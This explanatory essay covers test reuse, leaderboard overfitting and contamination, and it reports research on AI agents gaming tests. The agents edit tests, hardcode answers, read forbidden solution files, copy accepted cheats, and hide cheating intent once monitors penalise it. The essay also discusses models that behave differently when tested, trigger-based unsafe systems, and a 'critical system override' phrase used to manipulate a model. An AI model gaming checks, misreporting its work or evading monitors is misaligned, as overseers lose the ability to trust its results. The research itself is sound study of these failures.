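In a simulation, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to go with the label in both sets and combined them into a rule. When the analyst tested the rule on the held-out set in the ordinary way, its estimated accuracy was above 63%. With Thresholdout, the estimate stayed within about four points of 50%. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst could still find a good rule. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, so the simulations are better evidence for the method than for its guarantee.

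Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is designed for competitions. It compares each submission's score with the same entrant's best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again. The Ladder guarantees only that the published score is close to the true score of the best submission so far.

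For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Under ordinary feedback, the attack can produce an error of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows far faster with $k$. The Ladder does better because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by a step of 0.05 at most about 20 times, and every other response is a repeat. A million submissions can therefore produce at most about $2^{578}$ different sequences of responses, compared with $2^{1,000,000}$ if the entrant learned the answer to a new yes-or-no question from each submission.

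Even so, the proof would require about 80,000 test items to keep the error below 0.1 in this example. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack. With 4,000 items, its published scores were only slightly too good, while ordinary scores quickly became misleading.

An entrant with several accounts can get round the limit on feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a follow-up from the same year, gives a bound on the number of test items needed, which grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Many modern leaderboards have a similar weakness because they report several scores for each model, so a model can be best in several ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with only about $\log k$ criteria, the test-set size needed to track the best score under any weighting of those criteria can rise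 from the order of $\log k$ to the order of $\sqrt{k}$.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attack submitted thousands of "routers", which send each question to one of two existing models at random, and then combined routers by majority vote. When the feedback revealed only new records in the overall average, the attacker's entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. When the feedback instead revealed the separate task scores of any router that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. They leave open how often ordinary development produces such false winners, and few developers would submit 32,768 random routers.

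### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Honest competitors seem to overfit much less than these attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from a competition to predict the quality of photographs. The website Kaggle scored them on 3,600 public items during the contest and on 8,400 private ones for the final ranking. The public and private scores differed by no more than chance would explain, and replacing Kaggle's feedback with the Ladder hardly changed the leaderboard.

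Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two image-recognition test sets that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources, matched the categories and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. The new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, had 2,000 images, and the one for the larger ImageNet had 10,000.

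Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models' rankings barely changed. Each point gained on an old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

Recht and colleagues considered three reasons for the drop. The new images might have been harder by chance, but with 10,000 of them, chance accounts for only about one point. Researchers might have overfitted to the old images, but then the later models, which had had more years of tuning, should have dropped the most, and they dropped the least. The remaining explanation is that the new images came from a slightly different distribution.

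An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images and varied only how many paid labellers had to agree that an image showed the object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the set with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most. The experiment can't rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every model's score on it by about the same number of points, which would have left the rankings unchanged.

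The old test was therefore a good guide for choosing between models, but a poor basis for a claim about any one of them. The model with the best score on the old ImageNet test got 17% of those images wrong and 28% of the new ones. Anyone who took 17% as its failure rate would have badly underestimated its error rate on the new images, mostly because the inputs had changed.

Direct tests of tuning on the test set have found small effects too. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each model design, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the network learns. They picked the best combination using either the test set or a separate set kept for that choice, which machine-learning researchers call a "validation set". Picking on the test set raised average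 scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points, which was usually less than the variation between repeated runs.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every design on the test set, the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks and only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. Tuning one design on the test set but not its rivals made the comparison unfair, and 18 of the 40 designs overtook a competitor this way. Random search doesn't use earlier results to pick later settings, so the researchers warn that more adaptive methods might overfit more.

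In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks. An agent trained a model, received its score on a selection set, and used that score to decide what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, the scores on a held-out set that the agents never saw stayed close to the selection scores.

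The researchers then replaced the scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent had beaten its own best. The agents' models did as well as before or slightly better on held-out data. Such sparse feedback also permits a guarantee. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million feedback histories can lead to the seventh improved model, so a selection set of 5,000 items is enough to estimate that model's accuracy to within 4.7 points. The differences they observed were at most 1.9 points.

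Bertran and colleagues think reuse does little harm because good strategies have short descriptions. There are only so many short descriptions, so a search that ends in one has in effect chosen from a limited list. They asked fresh agents to reproduce the models from descriptions of at most 32 tokens, and the reproductions matched the originals to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. The agents also relied on extensive background knowledge about machine learning, which the count leaves out. Leaving it out is legitimate as long as none of that knowledge came from the test items.

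The result changed when the agents could read the selection items and were told to maximise the score by any means. Some agents trained their models on those items. At 38 of 102 recorded stages, the selection score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents given a 128-token description failed to reproduce any of these 38, so the description test flagged them all. It also flagged six of the other 64 stages.

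Searching over whole programs may be more dangerous than searching over training recipes, because a program can fit the quirks of its evaluator in more ways. Some of the evolved programs that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored had fit such quirks.

### Private variants and leaked questions

Commercial leaderboards give developers a reason to pick the model variant that scored highest, even if it did so by luck. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users, who enter a prompt and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

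Researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a company allowed to publish the higher score still benefits from it. If 27 identical variants had margins that wide, the best would score roughly 20 points too high by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

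Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had nothing to do with Arena's data. The Decoder reported that Arena also defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the variant that people like best. That is a fair reason to choose a variant this way, but it doesn't justify using the same votes as evidence of how good the chosen variant is. Counting only new votes, cast after the choice, would remove the part of the advantage that is due to luck.

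New votes would not show whether a model is good only at the kinds of things Arena users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A held-out test of Arena prompts would show the same improvement, because its prompts would be new but of the same type.

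A test also stops being held out if its questions end up in the training data, even if the developer has only one candidate. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to avoid when models learn from much of the internet. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have not yet been trained further for chat or other tasks, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

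Replacing a leaked test can introduce new faults. Asgari and colleagues tried their sampling methods on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Dividing the test material

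A developer with a limited supply of test items has to divide them among building systems, choosing between them and final validation. Building a trained system takes most of the items. For CIFAR-10, Bertran and colleagues used 50,000 images for training, 5,000 for selection and 5,000 as the held-out set. Writing a program by hand may take only a few examples, which leaves nearly all the items for testing.

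The selection set needs to be larger when the candidates' failure rates are closer. Suppose one candidate fails on 2% of inputs and another on 1%, and their failures are unrelated. The worse candidate has about a 20% chance of doing at least as well as the better one on 300 tests, and about a 3% chance on 1,200. Too small a selection set may lead the developer to pick a worse candidate, but it can't make the final claim false, because that claim is based on the separate final set.

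The zero-failure bound determines the size of the final test set, but the developer also needs a system whose failure rate is well below the claimed limit. A system that fails on one input in a thousand still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 300 tests needed to support a claim of at most 1% failures.

Repairing a system that fails and testing it again on a fresh final set is also a form of selection. If someone tests twelve systems in turn, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on fresh sets of 300 tests, the chance that at least one system passes every test is about 45%. Keeping that chance to 5% would take 549 tests per set, or 6,588 in total.

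A single set of 549 items can serve for all twelve attempts if the tester keeps the items secret, tells the developer only "pass" or "fail", and retires the set after the first pass. Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so only one sequence of answers can precede each attempt, and the twelve attempts count as only twelve candidates. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in a second method, SparseValidate, which allows many questions as long as few of them get the rarer answer. However, a developer who hears only "fail" doesn't learn what went wrong and has to find the fault with other tests.

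## How do evolved and trained systems pass tests without doing the task?

Testing the chosen system on fresh items corrects for luck, but a bad system can also pass through a test exploit, a way of scoring well without doing the task the tester wanted to measure. Exploits can arise without anyone intending them, because the score is the only information about the tester's intent that evolutionary search and training use.

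An exploit is often easier to reach than a real solution. Suppose that one random edit in a thousand makes a broken sorting program score perfectly by a trick. A real repair needs three particular edits, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance, and the score doesn't rise until all three are in place. A random search would need about a thousand tries to find the trick, but about a billion to find the repair.

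In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 first-hand stories from researchers surprised by evolutionary search, many of them about exploits. They picked the best from 90 submissions, so the stories are good evidence of what can happen, but not of how often it happens.

### Wrong specifications, faulty scorers and accidental patterns

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would walk or crawl. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. The scorer measured speed correctly, but Sims had specified speed when he wanted walking. He fixed the test by giving each creature time to use up the energy of its starting position before scoring began.

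GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, exploited another incomplete specification. It scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

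In another GenProg experiment, the specification was reasonable but the scorer was faulty. The scorer compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. One program deleted those files, and the scorer then gave every program full marks. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in both experiments by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

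An accidental pattern in the inputs can also reveal a test's answers. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They changed the edible objects at random in each generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat after meeting poison and refuse after meeting food, without identifying either. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. These networks would have passed a held-out test from the original program, because it would have had the same alternating pattern.

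### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the 67 problems with Georgiev, describes AlphaEvolve in a 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*, as "extremely good at locating" exploits in their verification code. In one problem, the verifier accepted distances as equal when they were only approximately equal. A system can pass such a check by putting all the points in nearly the same place, which makes all the distances between them close to zero.

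Georgiev and colleagues also found exploits where a verifier checked a continuous condition at separate points. Suppose that a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

$$f(x) = \cos(20\pi x)$$

equals 1 at every point checked and −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster.

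The researchers made their verifiers stricter. For some problems they replaced ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, with exact fractions or extra precision. Exact arithmetic was slower, so in one problem they compared a fast but exploitable verifier with a slow, reliable one. In another, they looked for the largest solid "sofa" that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They divided the sofa's path into very small movements and rigorously checked which parts of the sofa stayed inside the corridor throughout. This method can only underestimate the sofa's volume, which leaves much less room for exploits. It proved that their best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, although they estimate that the true figure is 1.84.

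In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by putting simple questions to a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it. The best programs came to ask questions that led the model to include the formula in its reply despite this instruction. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, but cheap models were harder to make reliable, and the answers were still often wrong.

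In a second experiment, cheap models played three guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules, and a program had to question them to find a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that are logically certain to work, but they earned only $83 on average because the models couldn't follow them. After many rewordings, one program told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth, and it won the full $110 every time. A model judge that reads a candidate's output can be manipulated in the same way, since the output can contain instructions to the judge.

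### Coding agents that pass with wrong solutions

Researchers call passing tests without doing the task "reward hacking", because models earn reward in training for passing tests. It is convenient to measure in programming because agents can often read the tests they have to pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions gave priority to the specification, so passing all the tests required cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered software repair tasks in one version of the benchmark, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised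 the test inputs, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

Newer models still cheat on tests. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench, and all four cheated on at least 78% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's cheating rate on one benchmark will hold on another.

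Roth and colleagues' benchmark places the official solution and tests in a folder the agent can reach and automatically records whether the agent opens them. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of 87 completed tasks. A general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities cut the rate to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt forbade reading the folder. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban on reading the files might not cover running them.

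The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. The note in the folder, as the researchers print it, describes the files but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 used the solution but said so in its final report and offered to start again without it. However, the benchmark detects only the exploits that the researchers planted, so it would count an agent that cheated in some other way as honest.

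Agents also look for leaked answers when there are none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems, for instance by searching a project's version history for the official fix. Gui thinks that models learn this shortcut in training environments that do leak answers. That is plausible, since a search that never found an answer in training would be unlikely to become a habit.

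*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger tasks, such as building a database or an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while held-out tests combined those features. In one run, the agent Codex wrote a real compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. This version was 7,900 lines long and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search software selected versions using only the visible score, so it chose the table.

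Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and held-out scores a "reward hacking gap", a name that overstates how much cheating they found. Deliberate exploits were rare, and more often the agents had written features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. This is ordinary bad engineering, but like cheating, it doesn't show up in the visible score. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

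### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, a tester has to create a case where the model believes the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.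 If $R$ is the share of runs in which a copy broke its promise, the difference

$$R(\text{grader rewards finishing}) - R(\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

measures how far the model follows the grader when the leadership wants the opposite.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 16 points. A late version broke it in 87% and 9% of runs respectively, a difference of 78 points. The later versions also tended to side more with the grader on coding tasks where the only conflict was over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

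Training gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to exploit tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. The researchers had first checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the right authority.

This is good evidence that training on graded tasks can make a model more responsive to its grader, although the o3 results come from a single training run and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The saved versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. The late version already broke its promise in nearly 87% of runs before it read any invented documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. Its dishonesty fell sharply, however, when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An outside tester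 with only black-box access couldn't repeat this experiment, because it requires retraining the model.

### Exploits that spread between agents

A trained model can also pick up an exploit after training, from other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench problem with one wrong test. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

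Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, which software had marked "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

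Vaid considers two explanations for the cheating. The word "accepted" may act as permission, and the teammate's code also provides a working method. The evidence supports both. Of 68 agents who worked alone and had seen no cheat to copy, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. But most agents copied a cheat even when the file marked it "rejected". An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

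Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions on their first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So the habit seems to depend mostly on what is still in the conversation. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

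### Which remedies work?

Hiding the tests makes it much harder to fit code to them. In ImpossibleBench, it cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but this was partly inevitable, since an agent can't match a wrong answer that it can't see. It also made agents worse at the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from writing code that recognised the inputs. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That would catch an answer table, but it wouldn't correct a wrong specification, so Sims's creatures would still have passed a hidden test by falling over.

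Adding tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They think extra tests help an agent that can do the job but lacks the right feedback, and can backfire when the job is too hard for it.

Varying the conditions of scoring can remove accidental patterns. Bérczi often had AlphaEvolve's programs solve the same problem several times with its parts relabelled at random, and used the worst result:

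$$\text{score} = \min_{1 \le t \le S} \text{score}(\sigma_t(x)),$$

where each $\sigma_t$ is a random relabelling of problem $x$. A program that works only under half of the possible labellings has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding on five random ones. This protects against programs that rely on labels, but all five scores come from the same formula, so a mistake in the formula affects them all.

Researchers can also inspect the winners, which is how they discovered many of the exploits in the 2018 collection. But people can't read everything that coding agents write, and automated monitors miss many cheats. Zhong and colleagues' model monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheats on short problems, but only 42 to 65% on more complex software repairs. Inspection also becomes less reliable if its results count towards the score. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and others in which training penalised a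 model when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

Letting a system decline a faulty task can take less effort than any of these. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of altered software repairs, but on only 9% when it could flag a faulty task for a human and stop. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating on a set of short problems from 92% to 1%. But most of Vaid's agents, which had both a strict rule and permission to stop, still cheated once they saw that a cheat had been accepted.

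### Are exploits useful, and when does patching work?

Lehman and colleagues argue that exploits can help researchers by exposing hidden faults. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The software applied so much force that the simulator's number for it became too large to store and rolled over to zero, which was recorded as a perfectly gentle landing. This experience contributed to the idea of using evolutionary search to find bugs.

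This is a good reason to run a search against a scorer before relying on the scorer, if somebody looks at the results. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good too soon. The owner of the database that passed every visible test would have had no such warning. If nobody notices an exploit, the specification doesn't improve, and the owner ends up using a system that doesn't work.

Patching the test worked for Sims's falling creatures, for GenProg and for the networks that ignored their food, but less well for Peter Krcah, who wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung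 the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were almost ten times better than before, and Krcah saw why only when he watched them.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out, but the next search's result broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

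A patch seems most likely to work when it removes the whole source of the exploit and leaves the intended behaviour as the easiest way to score well. Randomising the order of the food removed every strategy based on that order, including any that nobody had thought of. Forbidding atoms from sharing the same point removed only one impossible arrangement. The physicists had tested their energy model well, but presumably on arrangements that carbon might form, and the search could also try impossible ones.

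## What if a system behaves differently because it is being tested?

A system can exploit a test by earning a good score without the intended behaviour. It can also show the intended behaviour during the test and drop it afterwards. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of small self-copying programs, came across the second problem by accident. His programs could perform tasks that made their code run faster, which let them replicate faster. He wanted to study how populations evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication in order to isolate that effect.

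Lehman and colleagues describe how his system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted only the mutants that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates should never have risen, and at first they didn't, but later they began to climb.

Ofria found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. The system deleted only the mutants that replicated quickly in the test, so those that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated quickly. Mutation had produced some programs that reacted to those particular inputs, and the test kept them, so none of this required intention.

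He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The system tested only new mutants, so each had to pass only once.

Repeating the test would have made it harder for a mutant to pass by luck. A mutant that performs the tasks with probability $q$ on each occasion passes all $k$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^k$. For $q = 0.5$ and ten tests, that is about one in a thousand. But a mutant that performs the tasks one time in twenty passes all ten tests about 60% of the time, and still gains a little speed.

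Ofria eventually solved the problem without relying on the separate environment, by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made diesel cars that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests, which take place on rollers in a laboratory. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

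More laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, because the cars would have passed those too. Researchers at West Virginia University had found it by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2017 the European Union began to require road tests as well as laboratory tests for new car models.

A system has evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. The organisms and the cars both had it in this sense, though neither was literally aware of anything.

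### How wrong can an estimate be after a clean record?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how large a tester's error can be when failures are rare in tests and common in use. The proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up at most a share $e$ of the test inputs and at least a share $d$ of the inputs in use. Loss measures how bad an output is on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the difference between the unsafe system's average loss on triggers and on other inputs.

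A tester runs one of the systems on $m$ random test inputs and estimates its average loss in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

$$\frac{dL}{4}(1-e)^m.$$

The factor $(1-e)^m$ is the chance that the tests include no trigger. When that happens, the two systems produce identical results, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. Their losses in use differ by at least $dL$, so the estimate must be wrong by at least $dL/2$ for one of them.

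Suppose that the unsafe system fails on every trigger and on nothing else. One test input in 100,000 is a trigger, but half of the inputs in use are. Then $e = 0.00001$, $d = 0.5$ and $L = 1$. With 10,000 tests, the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all, and the bound is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{4} \times 0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.11.$$

The system's true failure rate in use is either zero or 50%. The formula gives a worst-case expected error of at least 11 percentage points for any estimate of that rate. The actual minimum is about twice as large, because even the best rule, which is to answer "24%" after tests that show no failures, has a worst-case expected error of 24 points. The tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

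The zero-failure bound still holds for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, but it does not apply to the system in use, because the tests did not follow the operational profile.

The proof holds even if the system cannot recognise a test. In one of Srivastava's examples, a driverless car that rarely met snow in testing goes to an owner who drives only in a snowy region. A system that reacts to signs of testing is the extreme case. If every test carries such a sign and the system fails only when the sign is absent, $e$ is zero, so the bound stays at $dL/4$ for any number of tests.

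The result depends on strong assumptions. The unsafe system has to match the safe one perfectly on every input that isn't a trigger, and the tester can't have any data from use. Srivastava states that the bounds describe worst-case systems and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Many real faults also show up on inputs similar to the trigger. A car that can't cope with snow will probably drive badly in slush, so a tester who sees trouble in slush has a reason to test it in snow.

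Testers who choose each input in the light of earlier outputs face a much weaker bound,

$$\frac{eL}{4}(1-me),$$

which is about 0.000002 in the example. In the proof, triggers are scattered over the inputs so evenly that every input the tester might pick has the same chance $e$ of being one. Skill therefore doesn't help, and 10,000 tests find a trigger with a probability of at most 10%. But the scattering also makes triggers equally rare in use on average, so a tester who misses them has missed very little.

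Srivastava needs cryptography to make triggers common in use and still impossible for such a tester to find. The proof assumes that only the holder of a secret key can produce triggers in a feasible amount of time, and that the key holder supplies them in use. No tester without the key can then distinguish the unsafe system from the safe one noticeably better than by guessing. This result relies on the standard but unproved assumption that certain functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. It also fails if the tester can compute the function in the easy direction. The result is mainly relevant to deliberate sabotage, because somebody has to hold the key. It gives little reason to expect that ordinary training would produce a system whose failures are this hard to find.

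### What does compliance identify?

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026), Santos-Grueiro instead examines what a tester may infer about a system from perfect compliance. The main theorem concerns two systems that behave identically in every situation the test covers but differently in some others. No test confined to the covered situations can tell them apart, so a pass shows only that a system belongs to a class whose members behave the same way under test.

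This conclusion nearly restates the theorem's assumptions, because the theorem assumes that the second system exists. Moore's theorem is stronger in that respect, since it proves that every finite-state machine has such a double. Santos-Grueiro adds the effect of the test on the system. If a system responds to signs of the test, more tests with the same signs won't make the class any smaller. We also can't tell from the outputs whether the system depends on those signs because it is fragile or because it pursues a different goal when they are absent.

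In one simulation, an agent has to cross a grid that contains squares of deadly lava. Blue guardrails mark the bridge in every test, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava whether or not it detects guardrails. A second takes the safe path when it detects enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Across 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. In use, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

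Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated the effect in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. On new prompts, the model always gave one response when a fixed phrase indicated a test and another when a different fixed phrase indicated ordinary use. When the phrases were reworded, it gave the intended response in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of cases it gave neither of the two responses. The model had evidently learned to react to particular wording and could not generally tell when it was being tested. The demonstration proves that language models can acquire this kind of split behaviour, but it doesn't show how often they do so in normal training.

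A system can't react to a difference that it can't detect, and this puts a limit on the gap between test and use. Suppose that tests and real use are equally common, and that the best possible guess, based on everything the system receives, is right with probability $a$. Then for any behaviour $B$,

$$\big|\Pr(B \mid \text{test}) - \Pr(B \mid \text{use})\big| \le 2a - 1.$$

If the best guess is no better than a coin toss, $a$ is 0.5 and the system must behave the same way in both settings. If $a$ is 0.6, a failure that never occurs in tests could occur in up to 20% of cases in use. Santos-Grueiro's *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) derives a related limit from information theory. It also cites experiments by Needham and colleagues, who found that language models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, even with explicit markers removed.

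### Recognising a test and acting on it

A system might recognise every test and still behave as it always does. Many published measurements of AI models cover only whether the model recognises a test. These are often called "evaluation awareness" too, so readers can easily mistake them for measurements of changed behaviour.

Recent models commonly recognise that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor such systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's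 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

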